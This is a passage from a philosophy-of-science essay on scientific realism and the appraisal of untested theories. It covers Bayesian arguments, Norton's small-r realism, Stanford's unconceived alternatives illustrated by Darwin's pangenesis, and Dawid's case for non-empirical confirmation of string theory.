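Retail arguments can involve base rates too, but scientists can often estimate them. Magnus and Callender give the example of the W particle, which physicists predicted as a carrier of the weak nuclear force and then looked for in the debris of particle collisions. Other processes could have produced debris that looked the same. Physicists already had independently tested theories of those processes, so they could calculate how often they would produce such debris and compare that rate with what they saw.

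People also change their minds because of such arguments. Max Planck once forcefully opposed the idea of atoms, and he came to accept it because of specific arguments and experiments, without anyone trying to persuade him that most theories about atoms turn out to be true.

Vickers keeps an inference from success to truth, but he applies it to one theory at a time and makes it a matter of degree. In his Velikovsky example, the success with Venus moved a sceptic's degree of belief only from 0.2 to 0.31. Those numbers may be too harsh. Suppose instead that we begin at 0.5, that Velikovsky's theory guarantees a hot Venus, and that the chance of a hot Venus is 0.3 if the theory is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

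0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.77

This looks like impressive support, but the failure with Mars more than cancels it. With the same chances for a cool Mars as before (0.1 on his theory and 0.9 otherwise), our degree of belief becomes

0.77 × 0.1 / (0.77 × 0.1 + 0.23 × 0.9) = 0.27

The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. Astronomers already knew in 1950 that Mars is not hot, so a well-informed reader would have counted the failure first, lowering the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The success with Venus would then have raised it to 0.27.

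A precise prediction would have counted for much more. If Velikovsky had correctly derived the temperature of Venus to within a few degrees, and the chance of this was only 1% if his theory was false, even the sceptic who began with a probability of 0.2 that the theory was true would have raised it to 0.96.

Under Vickers's qualified principle, we should believe a theory's working posits once our degree of belief in them is very high. A successful novel prediction should raise that degree of belief, more so if the prediction was risky. A failed prediction should lower it, especially if the posits gave us strong reason to expect a different result and the actual result was likely without them.

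Vickers also answers Howson, whose example was a theory with an initial probability of 0.001. He says that in practice scientists would not consider a theory unless they thought it much more probable than that. This is plausible, but it describes what scientists believe, and a critic can ask how often such beliefs have been right.

The principle has other problems, most of which Vickers acknowledges. People can start from different prior probabilities, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. Evidence that is already known also poses a problem. Einstein was certain of Mercury's orbit before he had general relativity, and if the probability of the evidence is already 1, Bayes' theorem leaves the probability of the theory unchanged. When a prediction fails, scientists still have to decide whether to blame the working posits or an auxiliary assumption.

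Even when a prediction succeeds, it is hard to tell how much the success supports each posit if the prediction depends on several. With three posits, we would have to estimate how likely the prediction was to come true under each of the eight combinations of true and false posits. Vickers also admits that someone who follows the principle could end up believing something that is not even approximately true. He thinks Dirac's prediction of the positron might turn out to be such a case.

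### Small-r realism

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has given up looking for a general principle about which theories are true. In *Small-r realism*, Norton (2026) divides the usual realist view into the claim that our methods are powerful enough to discover deep truths about the world and the claim that scientists have already used them to do so. He thinks philosophers can defend only the first claim as a general thesis.

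His version, small-r realism, is that experience can provide very strong support for the truth of scientific claims, including claims about unobservable things. Neither experience nor anything else can provide certainty. Whether a particular science has such strong support depends on its own evidence.

Norton argues that a general rule for identifying theories that are safe from error would have to remove a risk that every inference from evidence carries. This is a good objection to rules that promise certainty, but it does not count against fallible rules such as Vickers's. Norton allows that his view is compatible with that of realists who claim only strong but fallible support.

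He uses American life-expectancy figures to show that we can live with some risk of error. A 20-year-old can expect to live another 55.63 years, or about 20,319 days. Someone who concludes every morning that they will not die that day will, on average, be right 20,318 times and wrong once. Similarly, some well-supported theories will fail, as classical physics did, but believing none of them would be a much greater mistake. The example is helpful, but it cannot show that failures of well-supported theories are rare, because actuaries know how often people die at each age and nobody has comparable figures for theories.

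Norton objects to the pessimistic meta-induction mainly because pessimists dismiss the evidence for present theories without examining it. Ptolemy's mistake about the Earth gives a modern astronomer no reason to doubt that the planets orbit the sun. Past failures are a reason for caution, but in Norton's view they do not outweigh the evidence we now have. He also thinks that pessimists undermine their own argument by using an induction to attack induction.

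The last point is less convincing, since a pessimist may distrust only those inductions that lead to unobservable things. Norton answers this in a longer chapter, also called *Small-r realism* (2026), where he denies that claims about experience are always better supported than theoretical ones. For example, the evidence for the conservation of energy is far stronger than the evidence for any report of a perpetual-motion machine. But a constructive empiricist can agree, since someone who believes only that the law is empirically adequate also has good reason to distrust the report.

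### Chemistry and quantum theory

Carl Hoefer thinks realism is appropriate only where we cannot seriously imagine discovering that we are badly wrong about what exists, according to French and Saatsi's summary in *Scientific Realism and the Quantum*. For him, this covers the core properties of atoms, how they combine, and our knowledge of electronics, but not quantum mechanics or quantum field theory, which he treats as tools for prediction while remaining agnostic about what they describe.

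This may seem strange, because quantum theory has made some of the most accurate predictions in science. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, gives the magnetic strength of the electron correctly to better than one part in a billion. But Hoefer expects a theory that unifies quantum theory with general relativity to replace both. Physicists also have several incompatible accounts of what quantum theory describes. On one account, particles always have definite positions. On another, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. A third adds random physical collapses that leave only one outcome. Craig Callender doesn't expect an experiment to decide between such accounts in the near future.

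Callender also looked for claims that all the accounts share, and found that the secure ones about a water molecule were not distinctively quantum. For example, the molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom whether or not the world branches. This supports Hoefer's division.

Saatsi's example of spin makes the division less clear. Engineers now use electron spin in electronic devices, so the reasons for believing in atoms seem to apply to spin too. Yet the rival accounts disagree even about what happens when silver atoms pass through a magnet that separates them by spin. Saatsi concludes that models of spin represent something real, but he makes no claim about what spin is like.

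Hoefer's test also depends on what people can imagine. Lavoisier could hardly imagine heat without caloric, and nineteenth-century physicists did not foresee quantum theory. Norton agrees with Hoefer about chemistry and quantum theory, but he points out that what is inconceivable now may later become part of science. He therefore treats Hoefer's confidence in chemistry as a sign of very strong evidence, not as a guarantee.

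### Whether a realist thesis remains

If realism about atoms means only accepting the physical evidence for atoms, philosophers may have nothing left to defend. Simon Blackburn, whom Magnus and Callender discuss, thinks the best explanation for the success of the round-Earth hypothesis is that the Earth is round. On his view, the success of science needs no separate philosophical explanation.

Arthur Fine suspects that realists who argue case by case still hold the general conclusion, and that they choose the cases that suit them best and imply that the others would turn out the same way. Magnus and Callender share this worry, because generalizing from a few cases to all of science requires evidence that the cases are representative.

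But retail arguments seem to rely on general standards. If the agreement between Perrin's measurements justified belief in molecules, similar agreement should justify belief in other things. Magnus and Callender concede that someone might collect the features that good retail arguments share and build a general argument from them, but they doubt that a list of these features would be short or useful.

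The general dispute also arises within each case. Van Fraassen can accept all of Perrin's numbers and still believe only that the theory of molecules is empirically adequate. Small-r realism is still a substantive thesis, because it implies that evidence can support the stronger claim that a theory is true. But it is much weaker than Putnam's realism, since someone could accept it and think that no present theory has enough evidence.

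Norton reaches a more familiar realism by adding that many sciences have very strong evidence. His examples include the expansion of the universe, which is supported by the motion of the galaxies and the faint microwave radiation that fills space. In *The Proliferation of Scientific Realisms* (2026), he defends the narrowness of his thesis by arguing that "scientific realism" has acquired too many meanings. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin had already listed ten versions in 1984.

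Most people cannot assess the evidence for a scientific claim themselves. In a 2023 book, Vickers proposed that outsiders check whether at least 95% of a large and diverse scientific community regards the claim as established fact. Norton replies that such agreement is a good sign of strong evidence but cannot replace it. The test is still useful to outsiders, and Norton's view offers them no alternative.

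### Theories and scientific practice

Realists usually read theories literally, but Norton thinks that even this should depend on the case. When a kilogram of water boils at 100°C under normal pressure, its entropy rises by about 6.05 kilojoules per degree. Physicists get this figure by dividing the heat supplied by the absolute temperature, and nobody disputes it. But they disagree about whether entropy is a real physical quantity like energy, a measure of information, or something else. So we can have excellent evidence for a statement without knowing how to interpret it.

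In *Practice-Constituted Realism*, Marques (2026) argues more radically that a theory has no content that could be true or false until scientists put it to use. A general equation of motion, for example, makes no definite claim about the world until someone specifies a system and its physical conditions. Scientists also decide which idealisations to make and which effects to ignore. Marques holds that these practices help determine what a theory claims, as well as testing those claims.

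Marques argues against local realism, his term for belief in selected parts of theories. He objects that selective realists, who use successful predictions to sort a theory's true claims from the rest, assume that the claims were already there. He thinks the no-miracles argument has the same fault, and would replace it with the argument that the success of scientific practices would be a miracle if the world did not constrain them. He also rejects the pessimistic meta-induction, because it applies the same conditions for truth to past and present theories. In his view, eighteenth-century chemists who spoke of phlogiston were not simply saying something we can now see is false.

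Marques is right that an equation alone has very little meaning. But the phlogiston chemists did more than write equations. They claimed that burning bodies give off a substance, and they applied this claim in the laboratory. Even if their practices gave the claim its meaning, its truth still depended on whether burning bodies give off such a substance. If changes in practice always changed the meaning, it would also be hard to explain how Lavoisier could disagree with Priestley.

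A weaker version of the criticism is more plausible. We need to know what a theory implies about actual systems before asking whether the evidence supports it, and this may be unclear for a theory that nobody has applied. On Marques's view, such a theory might not yet be true or false, although he does not say whether theoretical calculations would count as a practice.

### Theories without direct evidence

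If we judge theories one at a time, the general success of science and the failures of unrelated theories should have little effect on our confidence in an untested theory. Norton applies this to quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum theory with general relativity. He regards every theory of quantum gravity as speculative, because none has evidence comparable to that for ordinary chemistry.

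Vickers's principle has a similar consequence, because each person's degree of belief in a theory stays where it started until the theory is tested. Suppose one physicist gives a theory a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.5. The theory then passes a test that it was certain to pass if true but had only a 1% chance of passing if false. Their probabilities rise to about 0.50 and 0.99, and a second such test raises both to at least 0.99. Without tests, both physicists can keep their original opinions indefinitely.

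A field's record might be a better starting point. Boge doubts this, and asks us to imagine some fairly successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece. Boge argues that we would not expect a new forecaster to do well merely because she also talks about the weather, and would want to know whether she shares the others' methods and ideas. Nyström replies that if we know nothing else about her, the others' record is a reasonable guide, and anyone who expects her to do worse has to identify a relevant difference. Theories of quantum gravity do differ in a relevant way from earlier theories in physics, which succeeded at energies that experimenters could reach. The most distinctive effects of quantum gravity are usually expected at energies far beyond those.

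## Reserving belief until a theory has been tested

Some philosophers and physicists think that nobody should believe an untested theory, however much it explains, because there may be a better theory that nobody has thought of.

### The best of a bad lot

This argument goes back to van Fraassen's criticism of inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Scientists can compare a theory only with rivals that someone has proposed, so the one they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". Believing a theory means at least thinking it more likely true than false. Anyone who concludes that a theory is probably true because it is the best we have must therefore already think that the truth is probably among the theories proposed so far, and comparing those theories cannot show that it is.

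Suppose physicists have three theories of a phenomenon and think there is a 40% chance that one of them is true. Even if the best one gets three quarters of that 40%, its probability is only 30%. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, add that the problem would remain even if the best explanation were generally true, since scientists can choose only from the explanations they have come up with.

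One reply is that people have a natural talent for finding the right range of theories, perhaps because of evolution. Van Fraassen answers that natural selection favours what worked in the past, which does not make our new theories more likely to be true. Alvin Plantinga suggested that God made us able to find the truth. Van Fraassen replies that such an ability might help us tell love from lust without helping us find the truth about quarks.

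Van Fraassen allows that someone can rationally believe a theory because it explains a lot, but he thinks it irrational to make a rule of doing so or to hold that reason requires it. A physicist can therefore use the bad-lot argument to justify suspending judgement about an untested theory, but not to show that a colleague who believes it is irrational.

Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, distinguishes philosophers who revise inference to the best explanation to meet the objection from those who reject the objection as fallacious, incoherent or misguided. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, revises the inference. On his version, people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, usually fairly late in an inquiry. This would rule out believing most new theories. But it does not obviously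 require a test, so a theory that many people have studied for decades might qualify without one.

Tested theories can have unknown rivals too, but a test can count against rivals that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes an analogy between theories and curves drawn through points on a graph. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves, including ones that nobody has drawn, but infinitely many others always remain.

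In the example of the three theories, suppose the best one makes a precise prediction that has only a 2% chance of coming true if the theory is false. If the prediction succeeds, the theory's probability rises from 30% to about 96%. The weak point of this calculation is the 2% figure, which is partly a guess about what unknown theories would predict. If the figure were 50%, the theory's probability would rise only to 46%.

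### Rivals that scientists failed to imagine

Scientists' past record is part of the evidence for whether their theories usually include the true one. John Stuart Mill thought that for any set of facts there were probably a thousand possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Duhem similarly argued that refuting by experiment the theory that light consists of tiny projectiles would prove that light is a wave only if those were the only two possibilities.

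In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), Kyle Stanford turned this suspicion into a historical argument. Other critics had tried to prove that every theory has a rival that makes exactly the same predictions. Stanford finds most of these rivals unconvincing because they resemble the old worry that a powerful being might be deceiving us about everything. He argues that to cast doubt on a theory, a rival only has to fit the evidence available now, provided that there is another such rival each time scientists decide what to believe.

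His "new induction" is that there has usually been an unconceived alternative. For example, he argues that the evidence available when Aristotle's mechanics was dominant also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet thought of. He infers that our best theories probably have unconceived alternatives too.

Realists can answer the pessimistic meta-induction, which is about theories, by saying that today's theories have passed better tests. The new induction is instead about the people who think of theories, and today's physicists may be no more imaginative than Newton. Stanford applies it to beliefs that scientists reach by eliminating the alternatives they know of. He considers such beliefs most at risk when they concern things far removed from human perception, which would include strings.

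### Darwin's theory of heredity

In 1868 Charles Darwin published a theory of heredity called pangenesis. He proposed that every cell throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which multiply, travel through the body and collect in the reproductive organs. Parents would then pass gemmules to their offspring, where they would direct growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, how some animals regrow lost limbs (gemmules gather at the wound) and why an ancestor's trait can reappear after several generations (gemmules can lie dormant). It also explained how parents could pass on traits they had acquired during their lives, as Darwin thought they did.

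Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Darwin overlooked serious rivals to pangenesis that the evidence also supported. In pangenesis, the parent's body produces the hereditary material, which then produces the child's body. But parent and child might instead be alike because both grew from the same hereditary material, which passes down the generations without coming from the body's other cells. Either account can explain family resemblance, and also the return of an ancestor's trait if some of the material can stay inactive for a generation. Modern genetics explains heredity by shared material, as in the second account.

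Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between different breeds of rabbit. If gemmules travelled in the blood, the recipients' offspring should have shown traits of the donor breed. Galton bred 88 young in 13 litters, saw no such traits and concluded that the theory was wrong. Darwin replied that this was hasty, since he had never said that gemmules were in the blood. He also called the experiments "extremely curious", in a passage that Pearson reprints in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*.

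A few years later, in *A Theory of Heredity*, Galton proposed that a fertilised egg contains a stock of hereditary elements, which he called the stirp. A few of them develop into the cells of the body, and the rest remain latent and can pass to the next generation. He admitted that direct observation could reveal nothing about such small things. Even then, Darwin did not recognise this kind of theory as a serious rival to his own.

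Darwin was confident in pangenesis from the start. In February 1868 he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was "now stillborn", he felt sure it would reappear some day. The episode is good evidence that a great scientist can overlook an important alternative, although Galton thought of this one, a theory of shared material, within a decade. It is weaker evidence that the alternative was equally well supported. A theory of shared material does not easily explain how parents could pass on acquired traits, so the facts as Darwin understood them gave some advantage to pangenesis.

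Other biologists were also more cautious than Darwin. In *Presume It Not*, Novick and Scholl describe how George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis brought together more facts than any earlier attempt, but objected that nobody had proved any part of it. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed four things Darwin had assumed about gemmules, beginning with their existence. Both wanted evidence that gemmules existed and had the powers Darwin gave them, beyond the fact that such particles would explain heredity. Novick and Scholl call this standard the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal and trace it back to Newton.

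They use the case to defend realism in biology. In their view, Stanford is right that explanatory power is a poor guide to truth, but biologists have long known this and have asked for further evidence. Later biologists met this higher standard by tracing inherited differences to the chromosomes, then separating the chemical components of chromosomes and showing that nucleic acids transmit the traits. The same standard counts against believing a theory supported only by how much it explains. Lewes thought that pangenesis might be a "clue to great discoveries" but declined to believe it, which was the right judgement on the evidence he had.

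### Realist replies

Many realists accept that scientists overlook alternatives but deny that these alternatives are as different from present theories as Stanford supposes. Chakravartty argued in 2008 that selective realism answers both the new induction and the older one, because if future theories keep the parts that selective realists believe, it does not matter that nobody has thought of those theories yet. Psillos similarly argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if there is enough continuity between theories, the unknown successors of present ones will not be radical rivals. He adds that we have to weigh the general record of science against the direct evidence for each theory.

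Devitt agrees that even well-confirmed theories usually have unconceived rivals. But he argues that scientists have become much better at finding out about unobservable things, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. His evidence is that, as he sees it, more of the unobservable things scientists posit turn out to exist now than in the past, as a share of the total. This measure favours recent theories, because we use present science to decide what exists and because recent posits have had less time to fail. Still, electron microscopes and particle detectors have almost certainly improved our knowledge. Philip Kitcher asks critics to produce an actual rival, and promises to consider then whether it is a serious threat.

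These replies give little support to an untested theory. It has no successful predictions, so selective realism gives no reason to expect any part of it to survive. String theory must agree with general relativity wherever experiments have confirmed general relativity's predictions, but so must every rival successor, so this continuity gives no support to strings. The improvements Devitt has in mind are largely improvements in testing, which help only when scientists can apply them to the theory. Kitcher's demand is reasonable for a theory whose tests have already eliminated many possible rivals. Without tests, the lack of a known rival could just mean that rivals are hard to think of.

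Peter Godfrey-Smith and others give a reply that does not depend on tests, arguing that modern scientific communities are organised in ways that make them less likely to miss a serious alternative to a theory. This could support an untested theory if many researchers were looking for alternatives, but not if most were developing the same idea.

### Rovelli on appraisal and validation

Carlo Rovelli is a physicist known for his work on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he distinguishes the preliminary appraisal of a theory from its validation. Preliminary appraisal helps physicists choose and develop ideas before decisive tests, and it may give them some confidence in those ideas. For example, Kepler trusted Copernicus's system before it predicted better than Ptolemy's, and Einstein trusted general relativity before anyone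 had measured the bending of starlight. Validation makes a theory reliable, so the whole scientific community accepts it and society can use it.

Rovelli thinks only empirical evidence can validate a theory, because people are blinded by their beliefs and pile up arguments for them. He compares physics with medicine, which he thinks owes most of its success to testing statistically whether treatments work instead of trusting arguments that they should. He also points out that claims that a theory has no alternatives rest on assumptions that may be false. Supporters of loop quantum gravity also call their theory the only option, because they start from different assumptions.

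Much of Rovelli's criticism concerns the word "confirmation", which Dawid uses in its Bayesian sense, by which any evidence that raises a theory's probability confirms it, however slightly. So one rainy day in Madrid would confirm that it rains there every day. In ordinary speech, a confirmed theory is one that people can rely on. He notes that we routinely trust our lives to Newtonian mechanics, and that no sensible person would do the same with a prediction of string theory.

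Rovelli thinks that talk of degrees of belief hides the difference between speculative and established theories. He offers the Higgs boson as the least certain of the confirmed cases, with a probability of 99.9999%. But this is a misreading of the physicists' "five sigma" standard, which means that if there were no new particle, chance alone would produce such a strong signal only about once in 3.5 million tries. This is a false-positive rate, and calculating the probability that the particle exists also requires a prior. A Bayesian can also make Rovelli's distinction, by requiring a very high probability before calling a theory established.

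Rovelli himself uses Bayesian reasoning to argue that string theory has lost support. If finding a predicted effect would have raised a theory's probability, failing to find it must lower that probability, even if physicists can adjust the theory to fit. Many string theorists expected to find supersymmetric partners of the known particles, and Rovelli says the failure to find them lowers the theory's probability "dramatically". The size of the drop depends on how firmly string theory predicted them. Suppose the chance of finding them was 60% if string theory is true and 50% if it is false. Failing to find them would then lower a 50% probability that string theory is true to only about 44%.

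### Ellis and Silk on testability

In their 2014 *Nature* article "Defend the integrity of physics", the cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk objected to the suggestion that a theory need not be tested experimentally if it is elegant and explains enough. They were thinking mainly of string theory and the multiverse, the hypothesis that our universe is one of many. Following Popper, they held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. They proposed asking a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to abandon it, and not counting the theory as scientific if no evidence would. They also worried that a looser standard would damage public trust in science.

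A theory can be testable without being worthy of belief. Velikovsky's claim that Mars is hot, for example, was testable but false. Only theories that meet Ellis and Silk's requirement of testability could one day become worthy of belief through tests, and by Rovelli's distinction they are not worthy of it yet.

Ellis later softened his position. In *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), an exchange of letters in the online science review *Inference*, he agreed with Dawid that physicists can build up support for a theory before making any observations, and gave gravitational waves as an example. He still objected to the multiverse, because nobody could ever check whether this kind of support is reliable for claims that are untestable in principle. Dawid accepted that such support can never be as conclusive as a successful test, but he thinks it can justify a fairly high degree of trust. His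 disagreement with Rovelli is therefore mainly about theories that are neither established nor mere guesses.

### Untested consequences of tested theories

Ellis's example is a problem for the view that we should believe only what scientists have already tested. General relativity implied that gravitational waves exist, and most physicists believed in them long before detectors registered any. A strict rule against believing untested claims would have forbidden that belief. It would also forbid believing that tomorrow's flight will stay in the air, since every prediction is untested until the event happens.

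Unknown rival theories are also a problem for van Fraassen's belief that accepted theories are empirically adequate, because the rivals could predict different future observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that we need to believe this much to take full advantage of our theories, and that having to take some risk is no reason to take more. His reply explains why the belief is useful, but not why it is likely to be true.

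Rovelli says that established theories are reliable in their domain of validity, the range of conditions where their predictions have succeeded. On this view, we can believe that the next eclipse will happen as predicted and that tomorrow's plane will fly. But scientists often discover where a domain ends only by going past it. In 1850, astronomers had no good reason to think that Newton's law of gravity would fail for Mercury.

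Stanford's argument suggests a more useful question, which is whether an unknown rival that passed the same tests would probably have the same consequence. Any theory that replaces general relativity will have to predict nearly the same planetary orbits for next year, but its account of the centre of a black hole could be quite different. Gravitational waves were a fairly safe consequence. If changes in gravity take time to travel, as relativity requires, some sort of wave should follow, although rival theories could differ about its strength. From the 1970s, astronomers also had indirect evidence from two neutron stars that were spiralling together at the rate general relativity predicts for a pair losing energy to such waves.

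This test requires judgement, since nobody can examine rival theories that have not been thought of yet. It still allows belief in many untested consequences of well-tested theories, but it gives almost no support to the distinctive claims of a theory like string theory.

### Working for decades without belief

Van Fraassen argues that physicists can spend their careers on a theory without believing it. He uses an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains must either jump over a crevasse or spend the night in the cold, and either choice will probably kill her. She jumps, but this does not show that she expects to reach the other side. Scientists likewise have to work on some theory. Van Fraassen suggests asking whether they would consider their lives wasted if the theory turned out to be false. If so, they should consider the lives of Descartes and Newton wasted too.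 If they would be content to have found the theory's limits, or a new phenomenon that later theories must explain, their choice to work on it does not show that they believe it.

Many string theorists seem to reserve belief in this way. According to 4gravitons' *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?*, a post on a physicist's blog, almost no string theorists assume in their research that the theory is true. Most use it to relate different quantum field theories and to create new ones, and this work does not depend on whether strings exist. That is one physicist's impression, and some of the field's leaders have been far more confident in the theory. Joseph Polchinski, for example, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5%.

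An experiment can be worth billions even if the theory behind it is probably false, provided that a discovery would be valuable enough. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens calculated the value of a gamble by multiplying what it pays by the probability of winning. By this method, a ticket that costs 4 and pays 10 is worth buying if the chance of winning is above 40%, and if it pays 1,000, any chance above 0.4% is enough. Large experiments also test many theories at once, which adds to their value.

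Some searches depend on belief. The American gravitational-wave observatory LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 without detecting anything, and the US government still paid for more sensitive detectors. That spending would have been harder to justify if physicists had thought the waves probably did not exist. But their confidence came from general relativity, which had passed many tests, so the LIGO case is not an objection to withholding belief from theories that have passed none.

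Huygens's calculation still needs a probability, and so does any choice between untested theories. If preliminary appraisal had no connection with later success, physicists might as well choose what to work on at random. Rovelli denies that they do this, because he thinks the success of theoretical physics would be incomprehensible if theorists had no powerful reasons for their choices before the evidence came in. He should therefore accept that such reasons can make a theory more probable before anyone tests it. He can accept this and still withhold belief, since a theory whose probability rises from 1% to 20% remains probably false.

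## Arguments for trusting a theory before it is tested

Dawid has tried to work out which reasons of this kind can support an untested theory, and how. His method, which he calls meta-empirical assessment or non-empirical confirmation, uses as evidence observations about the research process that the theory does not predict. Finding a new particle that string theory predicted would be ordinary evidence for the theory. But if physicists spend decades looking for an alternative to string theory and find none, Dawid thinks their failure can also count in its favour.

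Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that the question is about what to believe, not only what to work on. A physicist may choose a theory because it offers good job prospects or is the easiest to develop. But people study fundamental physics mainly to learn about the world, so they also want to know how likely a theory is to be right. Similarly, Dawid argues, it is worth knowing that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody ever settles the matter.

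### The three arguments

Dawid's method uses three kinds of observation:

1. Scientists have searched hard, and for a long time, for another theory that solves the same problem, and they have found none. This is the no-alternatives argument.
2. Scientists developed the theory to solve one problem and then discovered that it also explains other things. This is the argument from unexpected explanatory connections.
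3. Earlier theories in the same field that met similar conditions usually succeeded once scientists could test them. This is the meta-inductive argument.

An electrician suspects a loose wire because the lights flicker, and then realises that a loose wire would also explain a burning smell in the hall. If she trusts her suspicion more as a result, she is using the argument from unexpected connections. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes Dawid's view that this argument resembles the usual reasoning from successful novel predictions.

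All three observations are supposed to support the hypothesis that few other theories could account for the same evidence. If a theory has no rivals, scientists who look for one will not find it. If theories in a field usually have few rivals, the ones scientists propose should often be right. The link with unexpected connections is less direct. Suppose a field has twelve problems and only three possible theories, which together solve all of them. Each theory must then solve at least four problems on average, so a theory designed for one problem will probably solve others too. If a thousand theories are possible, each might solve only one problem.

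Dawid does not accept every reason physicists give for trusting a theory. He thinks elegance is too vague to measure, and that nobody has shown by observation that elegant theories tend to be right. Dean Rickles has suggested that a theory deserves more trust if it leads to new mathematics. This can at least be observed in research, but Dawid doubts that it favours correct theories. Nineteenth-century mathematicians, for example, probably found spaces with very many dimensions fruitful precisely because such spaces went beyond what seemed physically realistic.

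### Why each argument needs the others

Scientists may fail to find alternatives to a theory because few exist, or because they weren't clever or diligent enough to find them. Someone who already suspects the scientists weren't clever or diligent enough will learn little about the theory from their failure.

The field's past success helps to decide between these explanations. Suppose scientists found no alternatives to any of ten earlier theories, and eight of the ten later passed their tests. If each theory had had nine equally good rivals that everyone missed, each would have had a one in ten chance of being right, and the chance of eight or more successes would have been about 1 in 2.7 million. Poor searching could explain why nobody found the rivals, but it would not explain why so many of the theories passed.

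Arguing from past success also requires a rule for choosing which past theories to count, because most theories that physicists have proposed failed, while most of those in today's textbooks succeeded. One possible rule, drawn from the no-alternatives argument, is to count the theories that, like the untested one, had no known alternative after a long search.

Theories can be grouped in many other ways, however. Hetzroni (2025), in *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, compares the problem of choosing among these groups to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but it would be unreasonable to expect the unexamined ones to be blue. A successful theory likewise belongs to many groups, and only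 some of them are a guide to the next theory. Hetzroni argues that scientists should choose groups by how the theories used evidence, or by a plausible hypothesis about nature, and not by merely invented concepts. "Theories without known alternatives" may not qualify, since it describes what physicists have thought of.

Unexpected connections can mislead too, because the problems themselves may be connected. Any theory that explains why the tide comes in will probably explain why it goes out, so explaining both is no sign that the theory has few rivals. But Dawid thinks unexpected connections are particularly useful when a new theory is much harder to understand than its predecessors, as string theory is. Physicists may then be worse at judging what alternatives are possible, and the field's past success may no longer be a guide. Dawid replies that if physicists keep finding connections,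 they must understand the subject reasonably well. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. The connections show that physicists understand the theory they have, but someone can understand one theory thoroughly and have no idea what others are possible.

*Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, gives a more general form of the argument from connections. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold had argued that, in Bayesian terms, a theory gains support from unifying facts only if it makes one fact informative about another. Copernicus's theory does this because it ties the apparent backward motions of all the outer planets to the Earth's year. Castellani and her colleagues reply that Myrvold's account is too narrow because it leaves out evidence from outside the theory's subject matter, such as the surprise of finding that a theory unifies more than anyone intended.

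Dawid concludes that none of the three arguments provides significant support by itself. At least two must be combined, and he thinks string theory needs all three.

### How ordinary tests depend on unknown rivals

Dawid's central claim is that scientists already make judgements about unconceived alternatives whenever they trust a test. If a theory T implies a result E, Bayes' theorem becomes

P(T | E) = P(T) / [P(T) + P(not-T) × P(E | not-T)]

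The last term, P(E | not-T), is the chance of getting the result if the theory is wrong. It depends on what the other possible theories predict, including those that nobody has thought of. A scientist who suspects that dozens of unknown theories would also predict E should treat E as only weak evidence for T.

Dawid's letter to Inference gives the example of two groups of astronomers who, in the late 1990s, measured the brightness of distant exploding stars and how far the expansion of the universe had stretched their light. The measurements suggested that the expansion was speeding up. Nobody seriously doubted the data, but they might have had another explanation, such as dust that made the stars look fainter. Astronomers spent several years ruling out such explanations before most of them accepted the acceleration. They could not check explanations that nobody had proposed, so they eventually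 had to infer that there was probably no good one left.

The same applies to trusting a well-tested theory's next prediction. Many theories could fit the existing data but predict different results for the next experiment. If there were a plausible theory for every possible result, physicists would have no reason to expect theirs to be right.

*The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Confirmation in the Acceptance of Atomism* (2021), also by Dawid, applies this idea to the history of atoms. Through most of the nineteenth century, scientists did not think anyone could discover an unobservable object, but early in the twentieth century they came to think that Perrin and others had done so. Dawid connects this change with scientists' new willingness to count judgements about possible alternatives to a theory as part of the evidence.

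He infers that if such judgements have some weight when there is a test, it is implausible to give them none when there isn't. That is a good argument against rejecting them entirely, but it does not show that they have much weight alone. A precise test leaves only the unknown rivals that predict the same result, but without one scientists have to worry about every unknown rival. The astronomers also had new data to help them eliminate explanations, whereas physicists working on quantum gravity mostly have to rely on calculation.

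### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, set out to prove that a failed search can support a theory. Their model has four variables:

- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate.
- F is the observation that scientists have not found an alternative that meets their theoretical requirements, explains the existing data and predicts the results of certain future experiments.
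- Y is the number of such alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone knows of them.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, which depends on the problem, the scientists' ability and their resources.

Two theories count as different only if they make different predictions and solve the problem in different ways. Changing the value of one number in a theory does not produce an alternative, because otherwise anyone could invent as many alternatives as they liked.

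The proof uses five assumptions:

1. F affects the probability of T only through Y. If scientists somehow knew exactly how many alternatives existed, their failure to find one would tell them nothing more about the theory.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. For a given difficulty, having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely. For a given number of alternatives, greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
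4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be empirically adequate.
5. There are at least two possible values of Y for which the smaller value makes T more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes F more likely.

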